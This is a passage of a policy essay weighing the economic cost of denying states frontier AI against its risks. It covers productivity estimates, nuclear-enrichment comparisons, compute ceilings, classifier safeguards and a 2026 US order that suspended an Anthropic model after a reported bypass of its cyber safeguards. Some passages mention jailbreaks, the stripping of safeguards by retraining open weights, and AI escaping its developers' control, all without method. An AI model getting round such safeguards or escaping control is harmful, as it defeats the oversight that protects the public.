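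The estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is near the bottom of that range. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* he uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain to the whole economy is the share of it that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving there. He assumes that AI could affect tasks that earn about 20 per cent of wages, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those, which leaves 4.6 per cent of tasks. On these he expects a saving of 27 per cent in labour costs, or roughly 15 per cent of all costs, because labour is only part of the bill. Multiplying the two gives about 0.7 per cent, and he concludes that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. By June 2026 his estimate was about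 0.55 per cent, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Firms would also invest more, so the effect on GDP is larger. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts it at 0.12 per cent a year, using the midpoint of Acemoglu's own range.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use Acemoglu's method and get a median of 6.8 per cent over ten years, about ten times his figure. They assume that AI can help with 60 per cent of tasks, that using it is worthwhile for half of those, and that it saves 40 per cent of the labour cost. They therefore apply AI to 30 per cent of tasks, while Acemoglu applies it to 4.6 per cent. This difference accounts for most of the gap, and the size of the saving matters much less. Their estimates range from 0.7 to 12.4 per cent, and the low end matches Acemoglu's figure.

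Economists at Anthropic, which sells Claude, started from an estimate of 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, then lowered it to between 0.7 and 1.2 points to account for tasks at which Claude fails and for bottlenecks elsewhere. *AI Economics* (2026), a comparison on a personal website, attributes part of the gap between this estimate and Acemoglu's to one difference in method. Acemoglu discounts tasks where AI would not be worth its price, while Anthropic assumes that anyone already using Claude for a task has decided it is worth the price. That assumption is reasonable for present users, but less so for people who have not adopted Claude, some of whom may have tried it and stopped.

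For excluded states, the most useful work compares countries. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, put AI into the IMF's model of the world economy. Each region's productivity gain depends on three things:

- **Exposure** is the share of its workers in occupations where AI's abilities overlap most with the work.
- **Preparedness** is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.
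- **Access** is the availability of chips, data and other AI technology, which they set at 1 where nothing restricts it.

They multiply the three together and scale the result to a benchmark country. With full access everywhere, American GDP is 5.4 per cent higher after ten years in their optimistic case and 1.8 per cent higher in their cautious one. The corresponding gains are 3.5 and 1.2 per cent for China, and 2.7 and 0.9 per cent for low-income countries. The optimistic case adds about half a percentage point a year to American growth.

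Cerutti and colleagues then cut access to 0.5 in low-income countries and in every emerging market except China, with export restrictions in mind. After ten years, these economies have on average about one percentage point less GDP than with full access. Output hardly changes in the rich countries and China, which keep full access. This is some evidence that growth from AI is not positional. But the model leaves out military rivalry, and it does not estimate what poor countries would gain if rich ones stopped. It also does not estimate how China would fare without access, although American chip controls are aimed mainly at China.

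Forecasters also expect AI to raise growth only modestly. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 experts on AI, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median person in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, against the usual baselines of 1.7 to 2.0 per cent. If AI progressed extremely fast by 2030, they expected growth of 3.5 per cent by 2050, according to the institute's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Even in that scenario, AI would add one or two percentage points a year.

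A small group of economists and AI researchers takes much higher figures seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested growth of 30 per cent a year or more by the end of this decade. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed twelve arguments for and against a roughly tenfold acceleration in growth and gave it even odds by 2100. William Nordhaus looked for signs of such an acceleration in economic data and thought growth of 20 per cent was a century or more away. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises both studies and gives two reasons why growth might explode. AI could do the research that leads to better AI and other new technology, which would speed up further research. Or machines could replace workers altogether, allowing the economy to grow as fast as it could build more machines.

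How much a state loses when it is denied AI depends heavily on whether some work remains that only people can do. In the growth model of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), growth can accelerate tenfold only if machines take over every task. If they take over most tasks but not all, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining work. Growth under ninety-five per cent automation could therefore be much closer to Acemoglu's forecast than to Aschenbrenner's.

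### Gains so far

Aghion and Bunel's figure of 40 per cent comes from experiments and field data that show large savings in programming, professional writing and customer service. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, writes that the evidence for gains still comes mostly from small-scale studies like these, and that AI agents that write whole programs are too new to show up in national figures.

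National productivity figures for the US are encouraging, but they rest on one good year and the measures conflict, so they do not tell us much. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, calculated that productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. Fortune (2026) reported in February that official statisticians had cut their count of new jobs for the year from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing, so each worker must have produced more. The Decoder cautioned that spending on data centres could itself explain the growth in GDP. By May, Federal Reserve researchers had found labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) giving opposite results, according to Fortune (2026). Labour productivity can rise just because firms have bought more equipment, an effect TFP is supposed to exclude.

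In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimate from records of Claude use in different countries, up to February 2026, that AI currently saves working time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. This figure is already larger than the gain Acemoglu expects from AI over a decade, but it measures the wage cost of the hours saved, and those hours add to output only if somebody uses them productively.

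The share of American workers who use general-purpose AI rose from 30 per cent in December 2024 to 46 per cent by mid-2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Worldwide, *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) uses Microsoft's data to put use at 15 per cent of working-age people, with much lower rates in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), Singapore's use of Claude is 4.6 times what its share of population would suggest, while India's is about a quarter of the expected level and Nigeria's is a fifth.

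### Forbidden to build, or forbidden to use

In the Microsoft data, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have the highest rates of AI use, at 59 per cent of working-age people, though neither leads in building frontier models. A country can evidently benefit a great deal from AI built elsewhere, so a ban on building AI and a ban on using it would deny the country very different things.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* distinguishes three steps for developing countries: adopting existing AI tools, adapting them to local languages and conditions, and advancing the technology by building frontier models themselves. The Bank considers the last step unrealistic for most of them in the near future, because it takes chips, vast amounts of data and some of the world's best researchers. Senegal would therefore lose almost nothing it could have had this decade if a treaty forbade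 it to train a frontier model, but its clinics would lose a tool they could have used this year if the treaty also forbade them to use one.

Countries such as India, South Korea and France would lose more from a ban on building AI, because they have the engineers and might find the money. They would give up the profits of a domestic industry and some skilled jobs, and their governments would have to accept somebody else's terms. They are also the countries most likely to resent the ban, much as India resented the NPT.

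Many countries could rely on American AI models the way Japan and West Germany relied on American bombs. Either arrangement lasts only as long as the supplier wants it to, as customers of Anthropic's Fable have found out. In United Nations University's *The Algorithm Divide*, rector Tshilidzi Marwala warns that companies already limit access for geopolitical reasons. A country allowed to use AI but not build it gets most of the benefit for now, but has no guarantee of keeping it.

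The World Bank expects developing countries to gain most from adapting AI tools, which falls somewhere between building them and using them. A health ministry that wants a model to work in Wolof needs computing power and local data, and the job is much easier if it can download a model's weights and retrain them. The ministry could still do this under a ban that covered only the training of new frontier models, but limits on chips or open weights would make it harder.

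### What it costs to be behind

Many restrictions would keep a state some distance behind the AI frontier rather than deny it AI permanently. A simple calculation gives a sense of what the state would lose, though it is illustrative and not a published estimate.

Suppose AI adds g to yearly growth, and a state always has the AI that the leaders in AI had L years ago. Its income then lacks the last L years of AI's contribution, which would have multiplied it by exp(gL) under continuous growth. The state therefore loses a share 1 − exp(−gL) of the income it could have had.

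A state that cannot buy the best models but can download open-weight ones faces a short lag. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures in months how far open-weight models trail the frontier, and the table uses four months for this case. For a long lag, the table uses five years.

| AI's addition to yearly growth | Comparable estimate | Loss at four months | Loss at five years |
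|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 points | Acemoglu's GDP estimate | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 points | Cerutti and colleagues' optimistic case for the US | 0.17% | 2.5% |
| 5 points | Well above the survey's fast scenario | 1.7% | 22% |
| 25 points | Close to Aschenbrenner's forecast | 8% | 71% |

If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, a four-month lag costs a state about 0.2 per cent of income, roughly as much as a bad month for tourism. A five-year lag costs 2.5 per cent of income for as long as the lag lasts. That is a serious loss, but many governments have caused one as large by mistake. If AI adds 5 points a year, a five-year lag costs more than a fifth of income.

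The more powerful people expect AI to be, the more they ask excluded states to give up. Those who think AI will soon transform the economy may still believe the danger justifies excluding some states, but they cannot also say that those states would lose little by going without it.

The calculation rests on several assumptions that favour restriction. It assumes a fixed lag, whereas a state excluded from new AI and stuck with today's would fall another year behind every year. After ten years it would have lost 4.9 per cent of its income at half a point, and 39 per cent at 5 points. The four-month figure also assumes that companies go on publishing weights, which a serious restriction might well stop, and that the state has enough chips to run what it downloads. Cerutti and colleagues find some encouragement in DeepSeek, the Chinese company that trained an advanced model with reportedly less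 computing power than its rivals, because it suggests that countries with fewer chips could still catch up.

The formula covers only A. A three-year lag at half a point a year costs 1.5 per cent of income, but Amodei compares a lag of that length to medieval swordsmen facing Marines. If he is right, a defence ministry would worry about P, which no income figure captures. A state in that position would have much the same complaint as one that had given up the bomb while its rival kept it.

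### Whether the neediest states lose most

If restricting AI mainly hurt the countries with the greatest unmet needs, that would be a strong objection to it. Marwala thinks lack of access to AI threatens the economic survival of developing nations, because it removes the path from farming to factories to services that made South Korea and China rich. The World Bank is more hopeful about the technology but also thinks it matters a great deal to poor countries. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls AI a lifeline, and the Bank says AI could let these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

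AI supplies expertise, which is what poor countries are shortest of. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that AI could noticeably raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7 per cent in rich ones. It also estimates that only 4.5 per cent of jobs in developing countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in rich ones. On those numbers, poor countries could benefit from AI nearly as much as rich ones, with much less risk to jobs.

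But an economy has to be able to use the expertise. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler's *Disruption without Dividend* (2026) found that workers in developing countries do substantially fewer of the analytical tasks that generative AI is aimed at, even in occupations that look highly exposed, so counts of jobs by title can exaggerate the gain. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) reports that poorer economies have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports that World Bank economists expect debt and years of weak investment to leave the poorest countries little money to fix this. Fan and Nguyen found that in developing economies almost all the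 value of AI use comes from a small group of professionals.

Imam and Temple's *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (2026) is the most direct challenge to Marwala, and calls the problem "a conversion gap, not merely an access gap". Using 1,097 five-year periods across different countries, they estimated that a country takes 16 years on average to leave the lowest group for capital per worker, and 44 to leave the lowest group for total factor productivity (TFP), which reflects how well a country uses what it has. Countries with below-median education and skills need 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, and those above the median need 28. Imam and Temple do not claim that schooling causes the difference, since countries with more schooling also tend to have better management, finance and government.

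Early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa were easier to import than to use, and often stood idle because farmers could not get credit, fuel or repairs. Mobile phones, by contrast, spread quickly among fishermen in Kerala, who used them to compare prices at different markets before deciding where to land the catch. The phones did not require a modern economy around them, because what the fishermen had lacked was information.

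The neediest countries do not seem to lose the most income over the next ten years when access to AI is restricted. In Cerutti and colleagues' scenario where access is halved, emerging markets lose more than low-income countries because they have more of the skills and infrastructure that turn AI into output. India and Brazil would lose more than Laos or Cameroon.

Income is not a very good measure of need, though. If a nurse in a village without a doctor can photograph a rash and get a competent opinion, a child may survive even though GDP barely changes. The World Bank favours examples like this. It wants "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work by text message or voice call on a basic phone. A rule aimed only at frontier models might not cover such tools, in which case the poorest countries could keep much of what they can use now. But better small tools often come from better large ones,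 so a halt at the frontier would eventually slow their improvement.

A country that cannot use AI now may be able to later. The World Bank and its partners, for example, hope to bring energy to 300 million people in sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. A restriction can last for decades, as the NPT has. A ban on using frontier AI that did Cameroon very little harm in 2026 could do it a great deal of harm by 2046, and its government would have to decide whether to accept the ban before it knew how much.

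## Whether dangerous uses can be restricted without the peaceful ones

Cameroon's decision about a treaty would be easy if the treaty could stop people from using frontier AI to attack power grids and leave every other use alone. Cameroon's clinics and schools would lose nothing, and its own grid would be safer. The decision gets harder as the treaty restricts more peaceful uses, so how well dangerous uses can be separated from peaceful ones affects whether a restriction is fair as well as whether it works.

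Suppose a technology does an amount of harm H and an amount of good B, and a restriction prevents a share d of the harm and a share b of the good. On a simple weighing, the restriction is worth having only if dH > bB, or H > (b/d)B. If the restriction affects almost only dangerous uses, b is close to zero and even a small danger can justify it. If it removes the technology, b and d are both 1, and the harm has to exceed all the good. A clumsy restriction can be harder to justify than a total ban, because it may prevent most of the good but only a little of the harm.

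People who dislike adding up harms and benefits can reach a similar view by considering whom a rule wrongs. Nobody has a right to attack a power grid, so a rule against it wrongs no one. But a rule that takes away a farmer's weather forecast because a stranger might misuse the same model burdens someone who has done nothing wrong, and whoever imposes it owes her a much better reason.

### From natural uranium to weapons-grade

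Critics of the nuclear comparison tend to assume that b is close to zero for nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see "hard lines between peaceful and military use" in the nuclear case but none in AI. They point out that a nuclear power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium, and they say neither process has a peaceful purpose.

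Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90 per cent. Enrichment plants raise the percentage by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, which separate the two isotopes a little at a time. Fuel at 4 per cent cannot explode like a bomb, so reactor fuel and weapons material are physically different. But the same kind of centrifuge makes both, and most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes in the early stages.

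Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). They use a value function, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the fraction of uranium-235. When a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is:

P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

An ideal enrichment plant, which never mixes gas of different grades, takes 218.2 kg of natural uranium (0.711 per cent uranium-235) to make 1 kg of 90 per cent uranium, leaving 217.2 kg of waste at 0.3 per cent. The work is 1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 separative work units (SWU). If the plant stops at 4 per cent, with waste at 0.3 per cent in both cases, the same feed yields 24.2 kg of reactor fuel for about 128 SWU, which is 66 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

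| Uranium-235 | Product from 218 kg of natural uranium | Share of the work to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0% |
| 3% | 33 kg | 59% |
| 4% | 24 kg | 66% |
| 5% | 19 kg | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 100% |

The early steps take the most work because the plant has the most material to get rid of. Natural uranium contains about 140 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235, and reactor fuel at 4 per cent contains only 24. (Other assumptions about the waste can raise the 4 per cent figure to about three-quarters.)

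These figures cover only enrichment. A state with reactor fuel would still have to rearrange its centrifuges and then design and build a weapon, so it is not two-thirds of the way to a bomb. But civilian enrichment is done on a very large scale. Supplying a big reactor with 20 tonnes of 4 per cent fuel a year takes about 105,500 SWU, which could instead produce nearly 550 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

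The other route to a bomb is through a reactor. While a reactor runs, some of its uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can chemically extract from the spent fuel. France reprocesses spent fuel commercially and puts the plutonium back into power reactors, so Klyman and Piliero go too far in saying that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose.

### Iran's claim to a right to enrich

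Article IV of the NPT protects peaceful nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment. Iran argues that the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment, while President Trump has called for "zero uranium enrichment", according to Outlook India's *Iran Nuclear Deal*. In October 2026, with the United States and Iran at war, a senior Iranian official called recognition of the right a "red line" but was willing to discuss the scale of enrichment later. Vice President JD Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in capacity, and asked why Iran needed uranium at 60 per cent if it did not plan to build a bomb. Mint's *Iran-US war* reports both positions and an IAEA estimate that Iran has 440.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, enriched to as much as 60 per cent.

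Vance's question is fair. Enrichment to 60 per cent is well above what civilian uses generally require, according to Zee News' *Not a single gram of enriched uranium leave Iran* (2026), and on the calculation above it leaves only about 2 per cent of the work to do. Iran has not ruled out diluting the material at home under international supervision. Its foreign ministry says Iran is not considering sending it abroad, according to JNS's *Iran*.

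But a ban on all enrichment would also stop a country from making its own reactor fuel. The 2015 nuclear deal tried to avoid that by letting Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent, which is reactor grade. Reaching that level already takes 64 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a limit on the grade alone would have given little protection. The deal therefore also limited Iran's stockpile to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride. Enriched further, that amount would yield less than 8 kg of weapons-grade uranium, under a third of what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

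Negotiators had to draw the line between peaceful and military nuclear uses themselves, using percentages, quantities and inspections, and they still disagree about where it should go. The line is less clear than Klyman and Piliero suggest, but it is workable because a country can have nuclear electricity without making its own fuel. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, and Klyman and Piliero describe the typical bargain as fuel in exchange for a promise not to enrich uranium. Such a country becomes dependent on its supplier but still has electricity. Inspectors can count the uranium at a small number of plants, so nobody has to monitor what citizens do with the electricity.

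### AI has no dangerous step to leave out

Klyman and Piliero argue that "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful AI systems". A system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes a company's mass emails could also write disinformation.

This seems right about a model as it comes out of training, so the bargain over reactor fuel applies less well to AI than it first appears. A country that imports fuel needs a further plant to make a bomb from it, which inspectors can look for, whereas a country that buys access to a frontier model gets the capability itself. Preventing nuclear proliferation does not require electricity companies to monitor how their customers use power, but an AI supplier can limit misuse only by monitoring what people ask its model to do. For example, when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June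 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around its safeguards, as it explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what states do than what they have. They cite the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and propose a similar agreement to limit the use of AI in influence operations. They also approve of the Outer Space Treaty, which lets states develop powerful technology but limits what they may do with it and holds them responsible for what their companies do. Rules of this kind have the lowest possible b, because an excluded state could build and use any model it liked as long as it followed the limits on use.

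A promise not to misuse AI restrains only those who make it and keep it, which terrorist groups will not do. It also does not prevent a model from causing harm that no one intended. Governments that fear these dangers will want to stop some models from being built or from reaching certain people. To do that, they need a line between restricted and permitted models that someone can check.

### Limits on training compute

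The most popular candidate is the amount of compute used to train a model. Klyman and Piliero accept that compute is controllable, since few countries make the chips, and the United States and China control over two-thirds of the world's supply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global "pause button" that would prevent training runs above a ceiling. It mentions 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs, as a possible initial ceiling. A data centre running at 10²⁰ FLOP a second, a figure the paper also cites, would reach that ceiling in about 28 hours.

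Al Ramiah and colleagues argue for a compute ceiling because compute is easier to measure than danger. Developers could instead test each model for dangerous abilities, but tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to look for. They also require a model that already exists, whereas a compute ceiling applies before training starts. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that compute is a weak measure of risk, calling it a pragmatic and indirect proxy.

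A ceiling is a poor way to separate uses, though, because it separates models by size, and a large model might discover antibiotics, write malicious code, or do both. Excluded states would keep everything below the ceiling, including the cheap tools that the World Bank recommends for poor countries. They could also go on using the large models that already exist, unless the rule restricted running models too. They would lose whatever uses larger models would have had, including peaceful ones.

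A fixed compute ceiling also gradually stops working, because better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a ceiling of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ within five years to keep blocking that ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise the ceiling regularly using broad tests of ability, with a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This is sensible if the aim is to keep d high, but it also raises b, because each cut would catch smaller developers and models that had been legal the year before. Centrifuges have also become more efficient, but no improvement in them will make uranium enriched to only 4 per cent usable in a bomb.

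The United States now sets a threshold in its export controls based on computing power. Under a November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence to send certain advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company based in China, Macau or certain other countries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is roughly the performance of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which came out in 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop people from getting round chip controls by renting computers in third countries.

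The threshold is the same for a Chinese company that designs drugs as for one that designs missiles. Small users in China can continue without a licence, but large ones need American officials to grant one. The rule also requires licences for certain chips going to Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia, whatever the chips are for, but it removes an earlier American control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

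### Limits on general systems but not narrow ones

Another possibility is to restrict only general systems and leave alone those that do one job, such as reading X-rays, forecasting the weather or predicting the shapes of proteins. This appeals most to people whose main fear is losing control of AI, because a program that can only read X-rays is unlikely to take control from people. A state that accepted this limit could still get many of AI's benefits for science and medicine.

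Replacing general models with single-purpose programs would sacrifice much of their peaceful use, because people mostly use general models for programming, writing and customer service. A nurse who wants a second opinion on a rash, a letter to the hospital and a translation for the parents would need three programs instead of one, and someone would have to build each one in her language.

Narrow systems aren't always safe either. Klyman and Piliero's chemistry example applies equally to a system that knows only chemistry. It also isn't obvious what counts as narrow. Writing software is a single profession, but a model that is very good at it will also be good at finding mistakes in other people's software that hackers can use to break in. So this line protects best against loss of control and rather poorly against misuse, and a government would have to decide which it feared more before it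 could judge whether the line was in the right place.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Since Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024, developers have tried to add the peaceful "mode" that a trained model lacks. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure or asking it about sensitive biology, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for cyber defence.

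Fable's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they block computer security requests that are clearly harmful, and also ambiguous ones, such as a request to find the weaknesses in a piece of software, which a defender might make for good reasons. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. After a later update, blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users still get some help.

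For most people in an excluded state, this line is much better than the earlier ones. A doctor or an accountant anywhere that Anthropic operates can use nearly all of the model. The restriction mainly affects programmers and people who protect computers. A defender has to look for the same flaws as an attacker, so no classifier can reliably distinguish them by the request alone. Anthropic instead vets users and gives those who pass access to Mythos.

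Institutions without access to Mythos miss a considerable benefit. InfoQ (2026) reports that it had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that before June, 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. A hospital in any other country might have had an equally good reason to want it. A restriction meant to separate uses then separates users instead, which revives the familiar complaint about two-tier rules, though now about one capability and not the whole technology.

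Developers have continued to restrict dangerous uses by giving only selected users access to some models and functions. In September 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI did something similar that month with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use its full cyber functions.

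Safeguards that block dangerous requests have three weaknesses. Anthropic admits that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to "jailbreaks", techniques that get round safeguards. The safeguards also depend on the developer keeping the model's weights private, because people who have the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model further, as Klyman and Piliero note. And a classifier that checks users' requests offers little protection if the danger comes from the model acting on its own.

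### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government took a much blunter approach to stopping its misuse. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way round some of its cyber safeguards, and the report reached the government. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Reuters' account of the letter, carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models.

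Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. It left its other models running. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, explains that people can open an account with an email address, without stating their nationality, and can easily disguise their location. Even a perfect location check would not have shown that an engineer in San Francisco was a foreign national.

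Mondaq calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and had long advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority for the order plausible and the facts unclear.

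On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

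The government was worried about one of Fable's capabilities, but it cut off access to the whole model. Lawyers, teachers and biologists lost the model along with hackers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter applied to the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. The order also covered every foreign country, although the stated fear was about a few of them. In the nuclear case, a government can restrict Iran's centrifuges without shutting down Belgium's reactors.

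How much harm the order prevented is disputed. Anthropic, which was defending its own product, said that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. If so, d was close to zero, because anyone who wanted those results could get them elsewhere, and the order would fail the test at the start of this section by a wide margin. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it. The government has not published enough of its reasoning for outsiders to judge which account is right.

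There are still some reasons to defend the order. Officials had a report of a weakness in a very capable model that many people could already use, and they may not have been able to tell quickly how serious the weakness was. Users could go back to Opus 4.8, so for less than three weeks they lost the difference between two good models, which is a small part of what AI is worth to them. The White House adviser David Sacks also said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return as soon as possible. Withdrawing a whole model is much easier to defend as a temporary measure while someone checks the facts than as a permanent policy.

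The order in which the models came back is harder to explain by safety alone. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government knew who would be using it. That makes sense as protection against misuse, but it did nothing for allied countries, whose cyber capabilities had suffered from the loss, according to Axios. A French bank with the same need as an American one had to wait, for reasons unrelated to how it wanted to use the model.

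Fable eventually returned under a narrower restriction. Anthropic trained a new classifier which, it says, blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. For users this is clearly better than having no Fable, and it suggests that a government can often ask for a specific repair instead of a recall. But the repair took time, and it was possible only because Anthropic held the weights. If Fable had been an open-weight model, the company could not have repaired the copies that people had already downloaded, and the government could not have recalled them.

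This gives a government that wants precise restrictions a reason to prefer closed models run by a few companies, preferably in its own country. Excluded states have a reason to avoid relying on such models. In Europe, the order led politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands to call for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). A country that builds its own frontier model will no longer lose access when the US government is worried about hackers, but its model also won't have to include US safeguards.

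## The argument that the risk of catastrophe outweighs the loss

Some people fear that a Brazilian frontier model without American safeguards could one day kill people all over the world, by helping a terrorist start a pandemic or by escaping its developers' control. If the worst it could do was help someone rob Brazilian banks, it would be mainly Brazil's concern. But they think the danger to everyone matters more than anything Brazil would lose by going without the model. On their view, it is right to deny states nuclear weapons because of how many people those weapons could kill, not because they are weapons, so if AI could kill as many, it would be right to restrict AI too, however useful it was.

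A thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom supports this view. He imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the measures Bostrom thinks might follow, from a ban on research in nuclear physics to the elimination of all glass, metal or sources of electric current. None of these is a weapon, and few things are more useful than metal and electricity. If governments could reasonably consider giving them up, then a technology's usefulness does not by itself rule out restricting it.

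But eliminating metal or electricity would itself cause mass death, because the world could no longer feed most of its people. "However useful" is therefore too strong. Anyone who defends a restriction has to count what people would lose, because a large enough loss also kills people.

The nuclear precedent also supports the argument less than it seems to. The NPT shows at most that a great danger can justify a small sacrifice, and restricting AI may require a large one. Most states lose little that their people need when they go without nuclear weapons, so even a moderate danger is enough to justify denying them these weapons. Calling something a weapon is a rough way of saying that people can do without it. They cannot do without AI as easily, so the danger from AI has to be larger or more certain to justify restricting it.

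### Keeping AI from terrorists and pariah states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in detail for controlling AI the way states control nuclear, chemical and biological materials. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They would restrict a technology with both civilian and military uses if it helps attackers more than defenders and an attack could be catastrophic, but let it spread freely if it helps defenders more.

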